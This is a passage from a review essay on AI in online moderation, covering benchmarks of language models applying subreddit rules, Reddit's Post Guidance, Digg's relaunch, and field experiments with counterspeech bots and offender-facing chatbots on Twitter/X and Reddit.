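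A model cannot take responsibility for removing a post, so Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people or supplement their deliberations, and that members should be able to contest decisions about their posts. Rules Hub lets a subreddit use the model as an assistant that queues posts for moderators to decide on, but it also lets a subreddit have the model remove posts without review. Reddit leaves that choice to the moderators, and the members whose posts are removed have no vote on it.

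*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* contains an argument but no experiment. Its prediction about lost expertise is plausible, but measuring the effect would require comparing subreddits before and after they automated a rule. Automation could also add to moderators' expertise if they spent the time they saved talking with members.

### How well models apply a community's own rules

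*LLM-Mod*, an early study of the technology, gave GPT-3.5 (an OpenAI model now long out of date) the rules of several subreddits and asked it whether 744 posts broke any of them. The model correctly passed 554 of the 600 acceptable posts (92.3 percent) and caught 62 of the 144 posts that broke a rule (43.1 percent).

The model did best when a violation contained telltale words, such as "homework" in a subreddit that bans homework questions. It did badly when it had to infer the writer's attitude. One r/changemyview post reported a friend's opinion that running is the best exercise and added that the writer had had better results from lifting weights. The post broke the rules because the writer did not hold the view in its title, but the model did not flag it. The model also flagged a pun about being "straight" in r/jokes as derogatory, then reversed its answer when the researchers, acting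 as a moderator, told it that the joke was not discriminatory. Moderators may find it useful that the model accepts correction, but it changes its answers too easily to provide a good second opinion.

The test was also rather artificial. The researchers could not obtain posts that moderators had removed, so they found some violations themselves, wrote others and had ChatGPT generate the rest. They avoided violations that a keyword filter could catch. Only two subreddits, r/changemyview and r/explainlikeimfive, supplied both acceptable and forbidden posts, so part of the difference between the two scores may come from differences between communities.

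*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, May 2026) is a much larger test, with 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 Reddit communities, covering 2,885 rules and nine languages. Each violation is paired with a comment from the same discussion that did not break that rule. The model receives a comment and the community's rules and must choose the rule the comment breaks or answer "none". Since half of the comments are acceptable, a program that always answers "none" scores 50 percent.

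GPT-5.2, a far more capable OpenAI model than GPT-3.5, scored 55.0 percent when it was given only the comment and the rules, and 57.7 percent with the most helpful selection of surrounding context. Without the context, it identified the correct rule for 40.9 percent of the violations and cleared 69.2 percent of the acceptable comments. A subreddit that let it remove everything it flagged would have lost nearly a third of the acceptable comments in the test. A few of those may have broken some other rule, but not enough to change that share much.

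Models newer than GPT-5.2 are now available and may do better, but a better model would solve only part of the problem. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues also found in *Decoding the Rule Book* that subreddits often enforce unwritten standards, which a model cannot learn from the written rules alone. Moderators also disagree with one another, so no system could match all of their decisions.

If so, models should improve when they can see how moderators have decided similar cases. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this in October. They used two models, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text as a language model does but return a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. For each comment, a search program found the five most similar comments from the same subreddit and supplied the moderators' decisions on them. These are Jev's results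 in the six communities with the most data:

| What Jev received | Correct overall | Violations matched to the right rule | Acceptable comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the written rules | 52.7 percent | 37.1 percent | 68.3 percent |
| All the written rules and five past decisions | 65.1 percent | 62.3 percent | 67.8 percent |
| Five past decisions only | 72.5 percent | 63.9 percent | 81.1 percent |
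| Five past decisions and the text of the rules they involved | 71.1 percent | 66.0 percent | 76.1 percent |

Adding past decisions to the full set of rules raised the score by more than 12 points. The score was higher still with past decisions alone, but that isn't a fair comparison because Jev only had to choose among the few rules that had come up in those five cases, which is easier. The last two rows share the same short list of answers, so comparing them is a fairer test of what the written rules contribute. With the text of the rules, Jev identified slightly more violations but also wrongly flagged more acceptable comments, so its overall score barely changed.

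Past decisions helped less across the full range of communities, many of which have fewer past cases to draw on. They raised Jev's score there from 48.4 to 53.6 percent, still below GPT-5.2's. Laya gained little from them on that wider test and did slightly worse with them in the six large communities. Mazzoni and Failla point out that past decisions also pass on any inconsistency or bias the moderators showed.

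These results raise doubts about Reddit's order of release. A new subreddit has written rules but almost no past decisions, and models have scored close to 50 percent under those conditions. The large subreddits that Reddit considers too complicated for now have years of decisions that a model could learn from. But a new subreddit probably has simpler rules and fewer unwritten ones. Neither benchmark tested Rules Hub, and Reddit may give its model more than the text of a rule.

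A small model trained for the task is another option. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on moderation records from Reddit and from Lemmy, a network of similar forums that volunteers host. Given a comment and a list of rules, the models identified the broken rule better than earlier systems. They also worked in communities and on rules absent from their training. Such models are cheap to run, so a community could in principle run its own rather than depend on a platform's choice of model.

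Moderators could also let software act only when it is confident. In the six large communities, Jev reported a confidence of at least 0.8 for 45 percent of its decisions, and 79.5 percent of those were right. Across the wider set of communities, the figures were 41 percent and 67.6 percent. Between a fifth and a third of the confident decisions would therefore be wrong. That error rate is tolerable if the software only queues posts for moderators to review, but it is hard to defend for automatic removal. Raising the threshold involves the same trade-off as in ClueBot NG.

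### Telling people the rules before they post

The evidence from Reddit is better for a gentler use of the same rules, showing them to people in advance. J. Nathan Matias's r/science experiment, published in 2019, covered 2,190 discussions in the subreddit, which then had about 13 million subscribers. The message about the rules improved first-time commenters' compliance and drew more newcomers into the discussions. One explanation is that people who had feared harassment felt safer joining once they saw that the community forbade it.

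More participation can mean more work for moderators even when behaviour improves. Suppose a discussion would draw 100 comments from newcomers without the message and 170 with it. Moderators would remove about 48 of the 100 at the old rate of compliance, and about 66 of the 170 at the new rate. The community would gain about 52 acceptable comments, but moderators would have about 18 more to remove.

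Post Guidance, a Reddit feature that checks a post while its author is still writing, deals with this problem more directly. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, presented it as a remedy for subreddit rules that are "sometimes strict and sometimes esoteric", according to 9to5Mac. Moderators choose what triggers a response, and the software can then show the author a message, block the post or mark it for review. A beginner who leaves a required word out of the title can add it and try again. Previously, a moderator would have had to remove the post and perhaps explain why.

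*Post Guidance for Online Communities*, the 2024 study of the feature, tested it in a randomised experiment with 97,616 people who posted in 33 subreddits over 63 days. With guidance, more posts were still up 72 hours later, and moderators had fewer reports to review by hand. The posts also attracted more engagement from other members. Newcomers and experienced members benefited about equally, and the effects were larger in subreddits that used the feature more.

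The experiment gives less support to the hope that clearer rules will keep newcomers on the site, since guidance made no difference to how active people were afterwards. On Wikipedia, well-meaning newcomers were less likely to return if other editors reverted their edits, so one might have expected Reddit users who avoided a removal to stay longer. Perhaps a removed Reddit post, which can take a minute to write, matters less to its author than a rejected contribution to an encyclopedia.

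The version of Post Guidance in the experiment used patterns and account details, much as Automod does, so its success can't be due to a language model's grasp of intent. The likelier reason is that people learned about a problem while they could still fix it. A false alarm also does less damage at that stage if the software only shows a warning, because the author can ignore it and post anyway. Reddit has kept extending the feature, which by March 2026 could check links against a subreddit's rules and scan the titles of image posts (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

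### Digg's attempt to start with AI moderation

Digg, a link-sharing site that was once Reddit's rival, planned to use AI moderation from the start when its founder, Kevin Rose, relaunched it with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. They wanted AI to take over the routine work that Reddit leaves to volunteers. To learn what that work involved, Rose bought advertisements on Reddit asking moderators about their biggest difficulties, then had an AI program propose solutions, according to CJR's *The New Digg’s Plan to Use AI for Community Moderation* (2025). Ohanian also imagined software that would calm down a user having a "terrible day" and hand out any punishment. Olivia Conti, a consultant who had worked on safety at Twitch and Twitter, doubted that people would accept this and warned that they might feel a machine was punishing or manipulating them.

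The new Digg opened to the public in January 2026 and closed two months later, with the company blaming a flood of automated accounts. Spotting bots was expected to be one of the easier jobs for AI, and Fil Jankovic, whose company Musubi sells AI moderation, had told CJR that such systems were useful against bots and fraud. The closure is weak evidence about how well software can judge what real members write, because the problem Digg described was the more basic one of telling which members were real. Reddit's older subreddits at least have karma and account-age thresholds, though Reddit now hopes to make them less important.

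## Automated replies to hateful posts on Twitter/X and Reddit

Counterspeaker agents cannot remove hateful posts, so they reply to persuade users to delete the posts themselves or post less hate in future. Researchers have tested whether this works in field experiments, which measure what people do on a real site rather than what they say in a survey. Five of these experiments, run on Twitter (called X since 2023) and Reddit, show the shift from prepared messages to replies written by language models.

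The researchers had no authority over the people they answered and decided for themselves which posts deserved a reply. Most of the researchers targeted racist or xenophobic abuse, which Twitter's rules also prohibited. Moderators of nearly all the large subreddits in the 2018 study of deleted comments removed racist slurs too, so the researchers did not invent the norm they were enforcing.

### The apparent identity of the person objecting

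Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested whether the response to a rebuke depends on who seems to be giving it. In August and September 2015, he found 242 Twitter users who regularly tweeted offensive content and had directed an anti-black slur at someone. He meant to include only white men, but 158 showed neither their real name nor their own photograph, so he must have partly guessed their race.

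Munger left 51 of the men alone as a control group. Each of the others received one public reply, which began "Hey man" and reminded him that "there are real people who are hurt" by such language. The replies came from four kinds of account, which varied by apparent race and number of followers. Each account had a cartoon man as its profile picture, either with light skin and a name typical of white Americans or with dark skin and a name typical of black Americans. It had either fewer than a dozen followers or slightly more than 500, most of them bought. Munger called these accounts bots, although he operated them himself, and only three men accused them of being bots.

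Only the white account with many followers had a statistically significant effect. In the week after it rebuked them, the men used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, after accounting for their earlier use. The difference shrank to 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and it was no longer significant after two months. Munger estimates that these replies, one to each of 50 men, prevented 186 uses of the slur in the first month.

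He had predicted that this account would do best, because people tend to accept correction more readily from members of their own group and from those with high status. But each group had only about 50 men, and use of the slur also fell somewhat in the other three. One effect can reach statistical significance while a similar one narrowly misses it, so the experiment is better evidence that the popular white account worked than that the others did not.

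The experiment also gave an early sign that rebukes can backfire. Among the 84 men who showed their name or face, those rebuked by the black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day over the next week than the control group. Munger had expected men who shared their identity to be more responsive to a rebuke. Psychologists call this kind of defiance reactance, and one man answered a black account with a burst of racist abuse. However, the 84 men were split into five groups of about 17, so a few angry people could account for the result.

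### A disguised bot on Reddit

In *Artificial intelligence against hate*, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) used a bot to answer personal attacks between members of two subreddits, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, for about six months. The bot replied to each attack within three to six minutes, a delay meant to make it look human. The researchers had bought an account with a history of posts and more than 500 karma points, and they gave it a male username because most people in r/MensRights are men. One researcher also posted a few comments a day from the account, on subjects such as octopuses and jazz albums.

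The bot assembled each reply from prepared phrases, without using a language model. After a friendly opening, it expressed disapproval of the attack, recommended respectful discussion in general terms, or pointed out that the person under attack had feelings. The researchers then compared the share of each recipient's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before the reply with the share in the 60 days after. As a control group, they chose people from other subreddits, who received no reply, and picked a random date for each.

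| Reply | People | Attacks before | Attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3 percent | 1.7 percent |
| General norms | 141 | 2.1 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5 percent | 2.0 percent |
| None | 437 | 1.9 percent | 2.0 percent |

Someone who wrote 200 comments in 60 days would have made about one fewer attack after receiving a reply. All three kinds of message did significantly better than no reply, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

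This was a quasi-experiment because the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. The bot's targets belonged to different communities from the comparison group and attacked others slightly more often to begin with. They also entered the study just after attacking someone, perhaps in the middle of a heated week, and might have calmed down without the bot. The comparison group makes this explanation somewhat less likely, because everyone in it had also made at least one attack and the group's attack rate did not fall.

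The study also counted only people who posted at least as many comments after the reply as before it. This excludes anyone the bot drove away and anyone who responded by arguing less, so the bot may have had a larger or different effect than the table shows.

### Asking people to imagine being the target

The clearest success for counterspeech came from prepared messages that humans sent. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*, ran their experiment between November 2021 and January 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. They analysed 2,102 people, probably based in the United States, who had each posted a xenophobic tweet. Chance decided whether a person received no reply or one of four kinds:

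- Traditional perspective-taking asked how hurtful the tweet would be to read as a member of the group it attacked.
- Analogical perspective-taking asked the writer to "think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter" and compare the two experiences.
- Perspective-getting reported that a friend or colleague from the group had received similar tweets and found them painful.
- Disapproval told the writer not to use such language, without mentioning anyone else's point of view.

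The replies came from six accounts that did not indicate a race or gender. Their profile pictures showed distant figures from behind, and each account had about 900 bought followers.

Four weeks later, 5.1 percent of the people who had received no reply had deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7 percent of those who had received one of the three perspective messages. That is roughly one additional deletion for every 28 replies. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the replies had no effect, was 0.003. Correcting for the number of tests raised it to 0.012, still below the conventional limit of 0.05. Among people who had received a disapproving reply, 6.6 percent deleted their tweet, a difference from the no-reply group that could easily be due to chance.

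The replies may also have influenced bystanders. Tweets in the control group received an average of 1.98 likes, compared with 0.91 for tweets that drew a perspective message. This result is less certain than the one for deletions, because its p-value rose from 0.040 to 0.080 after the correction. Gennaro and colleagues counted deleted tweets as having no likes, but there were fewer than four extra deletions per hundred tweets, so this would explain only a small part of the difference unless the deleted tweets were unusually popular.

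There is less evidence that people changed their later behaviour. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6 percent of the control group's posts and 0.3 percent of posts by people who had received a perspective message, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who answered the accounts rarely apologised. Of the 418 answers the researchers read, 13 were apologetic, 225 neutral and 180 hostile.

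### An openly labelled bot using GPT-4

*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik et al., 2024) reports the first test of replies from a language model on a real platform. For almost four weeks in August and September 2023, a bot answered Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees. Its account, "The Inclusive Guardian", stated that it was a bot and had no followers.

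A classifier flagged hateful tweets, and a search program chose the three most relevant articles from a collection of 23 that the researchers had checked. The collection included a fact-check of a falsehood common at the time, that Ukrainians could claim a Polish pension after a single day's work. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote a short reply that could cite the chosen articles, for about five cents. A reviewer had 45 minutes to approve or reject the reply.

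The reviewers were necessary. Every tweet the classifier flagged in testing was hateful, but in the field, reviewers rejected 238 of the 1,282 replies because the original tweet was not hateful. Without the reviewers, nearly one reply in five would have falsely accused someone in public. The accused person could argue with the bot, but there would be no removed post to restore.

Podolak and colleagues did not measure whether the writers of hateful tweets behaved any better. They measured the reaction of other users, by counting how many likes a tweet gained for each new view. Their final comparison covered 753 tweets that the bot answered and 729 that it left alone, divided according to whether the tweet started a discussion or replied to someone else, and how many views it gained:

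| Hateful tweets compared | Likes per 100 views without the bot | With the bot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a discussion, at least 10 views | 3.46 | 2.66 | 0.027 |
| Starting a discussion, at least 100 views | 3.65 | 3.37 | 0.279 |
| Replying to a tweet, at least 10 views | 3.31 | 3.62 | 0.775 |
| Replying to a tweet, at least 100 views | 3.79 | 3.19 | 0.148 |

The paper's main claim, a 23 percent drop in engagement, comes from the first row. This is the only significant result of the four, and it seems to come from a one-sided test for a decrease. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.054.

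The two groups were also no longer strictly comparable after reviewers removed some tweets. The reviewers removed non-hateful tweets from both groups, but they removed hateful tweets with poor or inaccurate GPT-4 replies only from the group that the bot answered. If those tweets were unusual, for example because they made vaguer claims, removing them could have shifted the average in either direction.

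The bot more clearly increased replies from other users. Among tweets with at least 10 views, these replies rose from 0.32 to 0.81 per 100 views when the tweet began a discussion, and from 0.28 to 1.34 when the tweet was itself a reply. Podolak and colleagues did not analyse what these users wrote, so the extra replies may have supported the bot, attacked it or both.

### Prepared messages against replies by Llama 3

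Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) report the most direct test of whether a language model improves counterspeech in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*. They searched X for posts containing words from a list of slurs and group names, and read the results to pick out the hateful ones. They recruited people on weekdays between 7 June and 26 July 2024, leaving out verified organisations, likely bots and anyone who had posted fewer than five times in the past week. After they excluded accounts that X suspended, accounts whose privacy settings changed and 15 people who opted out, 2,664 people remained.

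The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. One group received no reply. Two received a prepared message that did not refer to their post, and two received a reply that Meta's Llama 3 model wrote about their post. In each pair, one group received an appeal to empathy and the other a warning about the consequences of posting hate.

The prepared appeals to empathy were general, such as "Let's choose to be kind." The warnings were mostly about the writer's future. One included the phrase "the internet has a long memory", and others were about employers, family and legal trouble. The researchers rotated five versions of each type of message so that the accounts would not look too repetitive.

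In the system prompt for the tailored replies, the researchers told Llama 3 to play a social media user committed to countering hate speech. It had to consider why the post was harmful and reply respectfully in 30 to 40 words. For the empathy version, it also had to consider the feelings of the people under attack, and for the warning version, the personal and professional consequences for the poster. The researchers checked that every reply was appropriate before posting it.

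All the replies came from researcher-run accounts that looked like ordinary people's. The accounts had unisex English names, were at least three months old, and posted about things like sunsets. The researchers explained the experiment to participants only after it ended, and this concealment is an ethical problem in itself.

The researchers recorded whether each person had deleted the original post two weeks later. They also used a classifier to count hateful posts among the person's most recent posts in those two weeks, up to a limit of 100. Finally, they used Google's Perspective, a program that scores how rude or hostile a text is, to compare the average toxicity of each person's posts before and after the reply. These are the averages:

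| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13 percent | 9.07 | +3.44 percent |
| Prepared empathy | 3.94 percent | 9.20 | +2.99 percent |
| Prepared warning | 7.72 percent | 8.04 | +1.88 percent |
| Llama 3 empathy | 3.74 percent | 8.18 | +9.74 percent |
| Llama 3 warning | 5.21 percent | 9.16 | +4.54 percent |

Bär and colleagues then estimated the effect of each kind of reply with a statistical model that accounted for differences between people, including how much hate they had posted before. The prepared warning reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per person (p = 0.022), or about 11 percent of the control group's average. Llama 3's appeal to empathy made people 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post (p = 0.0345). None of the other differences from the control group were significant, including the four in toxicity.

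### Whether the replies backfired

The paper's title says that generative AI "may backfire", and its abstract says the same of replies written by language models. A model's reply can be compared with no reply at all or with a prepared message, but only the first comparison can show backfire in the sense of making things worse than no reply would have.

Four kinds of reply and three outcomes make twelve comparisons with the control group. Two of them have p-values below 0.05, including the reduction in hateful posts after a prepared warning. If none of the replies had any effect, chance would produce 0.6 such results on average, and two or more about 12 percent of the time if the comparisons were independent. They are not quite independent because they share a control group. A common but strict correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0042 here, and both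 p-values are well above it.

The evidence that automated replies do worse than no reply therefore rests on a single result, the drop in deletions after Llama 3's appeals to empathy. If the five groups were equal in size, about 38 people deleted their post in the control group and about 20 in the group that received these appeals. With twelve comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one significant result in the harmful direction about a quarter of the time.

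That result also has little to do with AI. The prepared, human-written appeals to empathy reduced deletions by 2.62 percentage points (p = 0.055), almost as much as Llama 3's did. If the drop is real, the most likely cause is something the two kinds of message share. Perhaps people don't want to be seen backing down after a public appeal to empathy. Even then, leaving a post up is a weaker form of backfire than posting more hate, and none of the four replies significantly increased hateful posting.

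Bär and colleagues have stronger evidence from comparing the model's replies with the prepared messages. Two of the six comparisons were significant, and both favoured the prepared messages. People who received Llama 3's warning posted 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a prepared warning (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose by 2.80 percentage points more after Llama 3's appeal to empathy than after a prepared one (p = 0.048). Again treating the tests as independent, chance would produce two or more significant results out of six only about 3 percent of the time.

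Both results are fragile, however. When the researchers allowed the effects to differ between X Premium subscribers and other users, the result for hateful posts was no longer significant (p = 0.107). Relative toxicity is also an erratic measure. Someone whose average score rises from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, counts as a 100 percent increase, so a few accounts with low initial scores can change a group's average a lot. This may be why the 9.74 percent in the table looks high but does not differ significantly from the control group's 3.44 percent.

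Other writers have sometimes confused the two comparisons. *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech*, from VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, reports that the model's replies were associated with an increase in hateful posts. That increase is relative to people who received prepared warnings, who had posted less than usual. People who got Llama 3's warning made about as many hateful posts (9.16) as people who received nothing (9.07).

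In the experiment, tailoring replies with a 2024 language model brought no measurable benefit. Bär and colleagues had good reason to expect a benefit, because other studies had found that models could persuade people in longer conversations and that explaining why a remark is offensive can work better than a general rebuke.

### Why counterspeech did so little on X

Gennaro and colleagues found that appeals to imagine the target's feelings increased deletions, whereas Bär and colleagues found that appeals to empathy, if anything, reduced them. The two experiments used similar accounts on the same platform, about two and a half years apart.

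Bär and colleagues suggest that the platform had changed. Musk had taken over in between, and they cite reports that X had become more hostile and less likely to remove hateful content. A warning about consequences is less convincing where people can see there are none, and an appeal to kindness may sound naive. The extra analysis of Premium subscribers, whose posts X promotes, partly fits this explanation. After Llama 3's appeals to empathy, subscribers posted more hate than non-subscribers, and their posts were more toxic. But the researchers ran this analysis on several outcomes and kinds of reply, so some of these differences may also be due to chance.

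The wording of the replies may matter as much as the platform. Gennaro and colleagues named the group the tweet had attacked and asked the writer to imagine one specific experience. Bär and colleagues used prepared appeals about compassion and building "a kinder world", which could have fit almost any post.

Experiments on "empathy" may be testing quite different messages, because the term is ambiguous. In *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025) sort replies into 25 strategies and complain that studies often leave it unclear whether the empathy is for the victims or for the person who attacked them. Llama 3's replies sometimes contained both. When someone complained that Muslims hate Christians, it expressed understanding of the writer's frustration and then objected to the generalisation.

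Bär and colleagues think it unlikely that their experiment was too small to detect modest benefits, because it was larger than earlier ones. But they divided their sample into five groups, and with about 530 people in each, a reply would have to change the share of deletions by roughly three percentage points to produce a significant result. Gennaro and colleagues found a gain of 3.6 points, with nearly 1,100 people in their three perspective groups combined. Bär and colleagues would probably have missed a benefit half that size, which would still matter to a platform that could send millions of replies.

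### Why the model's replies may have done worse than prepared ones

People received Llama 3's replies and the prepared messages in the same weeks, so a more hostile platform can't explain why Llama 3's replies did worse. Bär and colleagues suspect that some people realised software had written the tailored replies and felt deceived. They cite research showing that readers recognised tailored AI messages more easily than generic ones, and other work in which people reacted badly to sympathy from a machine.

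This explanation is plausible but untested. The accounts looked human, and the researchers did not ask people who or what they thought ran them. Their survey of 500 people checked only that readers recognised Llama 3's warnings as warnings. Prepared messages can look automated too, especially when an account replies to strangers with the same five texts.

The design also makes it hard to blame AI authorship for the result, because Llama 3 wrote all the tailored replies and people wrote all the prepared ones. Testing whether AI authorship matters would require adding tailored replies by people or generic replies by a model. People may dislike having a stranger take apart what they wrote, whether that stranger is a person or a model.

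The warnings also differed in content. The prepared ones focused on possible consequences for the writer, such as losing a job. Llama 3's often began with harm to others, which may not deter someone who wants to offend a group. Its threats could also be far-fetched. Someone who called a well-known investor a parasite received a warning about damage to their career and "potential legal repercussions". Someone else who called Joe Biden a Nazi received an objection that the label disrespected the victims of the real Nazis. It is doubtful that either post meets the United Nations definition of hate speech in the paper, which is an attack on people because of their identity, such as their religion or ethnicity. People who thought they were insulting a public figure may have found the tailored reply absurd, whereas a vague message about thinking before posting would at least not have misdescribed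 their posts.

None of the five experiments varied whether the account was identified as a bot. Munger varied apparent race and popularity. Later researchers gave their accounts a neutral human appearance, except in the Polish study, where the bot was labelled throughout. The accounts that changed people's behaviour in the first three studies all appeared human, and the most successful ones had bought followers or karma. An honest agent would lose both advantages. On Reddit it would now carry the "App" label, so the people it answered would know that the disapproval didn't come from a person they might want to impress.

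Disguise would also be hard to maintain at scale. A few hundred people who each get one reply from a stranger have little chance to compare the replies. If a platform sent millions of replies from one model, users would soon learn to recognise its style, and many would probably ignore the replies as they ignore advertisements.

### Newer models and the missing replication

Llama 3 is far behind current models, which might write more natural replies and make fewer clumsy threats. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no obvious difference in quality, but GPT-4 is now equally dated. Better writing would help if the problem was the quality of the replies, but would help less if people object to being corrected by a stranger or by software.

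More recent work on tailoring has mostly asked people to rate replies. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 ways of generating replies to toxic comments in political subreddits, using the even older Llama 2. Paid raters found replies more suitable and persuasive when the model had received both the preceding conversation and some of the commenter's earlier comments. Several other forms of tailoring made the replies worse. This suggests that Llama 3 may have lacked useful context, since it saw only the hateful post. But the raters hadn't written the comments being answered, and a reply that impresses them can still infuriate the person it is addressed to. That person might be especially annoyed to discover that a stranger had read their old comments before rebuking them.

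Nobody appears to have repeated Bär and colleagues' field experiment with a newer model. Other researchers have instead studied longer chatbot conversations (*Taming Toxic Talk*, 2026) and effects on bystanders (*Echoes of Norms*, 2026). Bär and colleagues' research centre, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, still lists their paper as a preprint.

Replications are lacking partly because outsiders can do little on a closed platform. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that companies constantly run experiments on their users but rarely disclose them, and work with only a few selected academics. Other researchers must rely on surveys, simulations or their own user accounts. A researcher with an account can send a reply, but cannot change how the platform displays it or find out who saw it.

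Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose using open platforms instead. On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, outside developers can build apps, feeds and moderation services. A research team that ran one of these could, for example, show the same reply with a bot label to some users and without it to others. The results might not apply to X, because people who choose to use a researcher's app are probably more civil than those who post slurs at strangers.

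## Chatbots that talk with offenders and how onlookers judge a bot

A public rebuke gives people a reason to look defiant in front of others and little chance to explain themselves. A private conversation could avoid both problems. Moderators rarely have the time or patience to talk privately with everyone whose comments they remove, but a chatbot might be able to. Jeremy Foote and colleagues tested this idea in a field experiment on Reddit, described in *Taming Toxic Talk*.

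### Inviting people to discuss their behaviour

The researchers approached the moderators of 58 subreddits, and seven communities agreed to take part. They ranged in size from r/unitedstatesofindia, with 464,000 members, to r/aww, with 37 million. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers' software searched these communities' records for comments that moderators or their tools had removed and that Google's Perspective program also rated as toxic. Requiring both signals made it less likely that someone would be invited because of a harmless remark.

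The author of each comment then received a message through the channel that moderators use to contact members. It introduced the sender as a bot designed by researchers and asked whether the person would like to talk. Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 (12 percent) agreed, and none were paid. Of those who agreed, 340 were randomly assigned to a control group that had no conversation and 553 to groups that heard from a chatbot. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 at first and later on GPT-4, both now old models.

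In the first wave, the bot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" One version then told stories about the harm that toxic comments do. Another appealed to norms, using a system prompt that contained the subreddit's rules and suggested pointing out that most people never post toxic content. A third tried to explain why the comment was inappropriate.

Many people found these bots condescending, so in December 2023 the researchers switched to encouraging introspection. They told the new bots to be "really casual and friendly", to set aside the removed comment and to help people reflect on their behaviour in general. One version began by asking what makes an online conversation productive, and the other asked whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of.

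### What people told the bots

Conversations had a median of three messages from each side. The researchers labelled each one for signs of hostility and self-reflection. In the first wave, 29 percent of conversations included hostility and 12 percent included reflection. With the introspective bots, 11 percent included hostility and 34 percent included reflection.

The gentler approach may explain the improvement, but it also attracted different people. About 20 percent accepted the first invitation, which mentioned the removed comment, compared with 9 percent for the second, which did not. Someone furious about a removal had more reason to accept the first. The experiment randomly assigned people to bots within each wave, but not to the waves themselves, so it cannot separate the effect of the bots from the effect of the invitation.

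Many people defended what they had written. One explained, "I only act toxic to other people acting toxic", and another enjoyed venting "from the safety of a keyboard". Some softened as they talked with the bot. A person who had insulted a man over his disgusting messages listened to the bot's suggestions and admitted to saying something they shouldn't have. Another described being lonely, asking for help online and responding to rejection with pent-up anger. One called the conversation "cathartic" and promised to spread less toxicity.

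Others resented being corrected by software. One asked whether the bot's purpose was "to piss me off", and another accused it of trying to control people's thoughts by controlling their speech. The bots responded calmly to insults, and people who were only trying to provoke a reaction tended to give up.

Stories and reminders of norms were especially likely to seem condescending. A reminder that most members behave better may carry weight when it comes from one of those members, but a person talking to a chatbot knows that it isn't one.

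### What the experiment could have missed

The researchers compared people's behaviour in the four weeks before and after the removal, using measures such as how toxic their comments were and whether moderators removed another comment. None of the measures differed significantly between people assigned to a chatbot and the control group. The table combines all the bots in each wave. Negative numbers mean better results with the bots, and brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data.

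| Outcome | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Had another comment removed (percentage points) | −2.4 (−13.2 to +8.4) | +0.2 (−8.0 to +8.5) |
| Average toxicity of comments (standard deviations) | −0.09 (−0.32 to +0.15) | +0.05 (−0.13 to +0.22) |
| Suspended by Reddit (percentage points) | Not measured | −0.8 (−6.3 to +4.6) |

According to the researchers' statistical model, moderators removed another comment from about 70 percent of the control group in the first wave and about 60 percent in the second. The first wave's interval is therefore compatible with a fall from 70 percent to about 57 percent, which would be a useful reduction for moderators.

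Averaging the two waves, with more weight on the more precise second one, narrows the range to between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 6. The experiment could have missed a benefit that kept 70 out of every 1,000 offenders from having another comment removed. It would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement only if the true effect was about 9 points. The best replies on Twitter raised deletions by 3.6 points. Deleting a post is a different outcome, but this experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

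The evidence on toxicity is a little stronger. The combined estimate is almost exactly zero, with a margin of about 0.14 standard deviations either way, where a standard deviation measures how much the change in toxicity varied from person to person. Social scientists often call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, so the bots probably did not change average toxicity by much.

The experiment provides little evidence about which strategy is best. Storytelling had the most promising result. It reduced the share of people who had another comment removed by an estimated 7.2 percentage points, but the interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 6-point increase. The estimates for norms and for both introspective bots were within 1.5 points of zero, with wide margins of error.

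Two features of the design could also hide a benefit. The chatbot groups included people who agreed to talk but never answered the first question, which dilutes any effect of the conversation. The control group also received the invitation, so if a message about their behaviour makes people more careful, both groups would have improved and the comparison would not show it.

### Why remorse need not change conduct

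Participants may have expressed remorse partly to be polite or to look good to the researchers, but many seem to have been sincere. Even sincere remorse may not change how people behave. Many participants already knew that their behaviour was wrong, and some called it toxic themselves. They had trouble acting on that knowledge, and a chatbot that explains why insults are bad can't help much with that. People also insult others in the heat of an argument, often after being provoked, whereas participants talked to the bot in private after the argument was over.

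Another explanation is that the people who responded reflectively to the bots seldom posted toxic comments, and so had little room to improve. People whose comments had been more toxic before the experiment were more likely to be hostile to the bot. The researchers find this explanation compelling, but the high rate of repeat removals suggests that many participants did have room to improve.

The researchers also considered whether reflective people had improved while hostile ones got worse, cancelling each other out, but found no sign of this. In the first wave, people who showed reflection were 13 percentage points more likely to have another comment removed than those who did not, though this could easily be due to chance.

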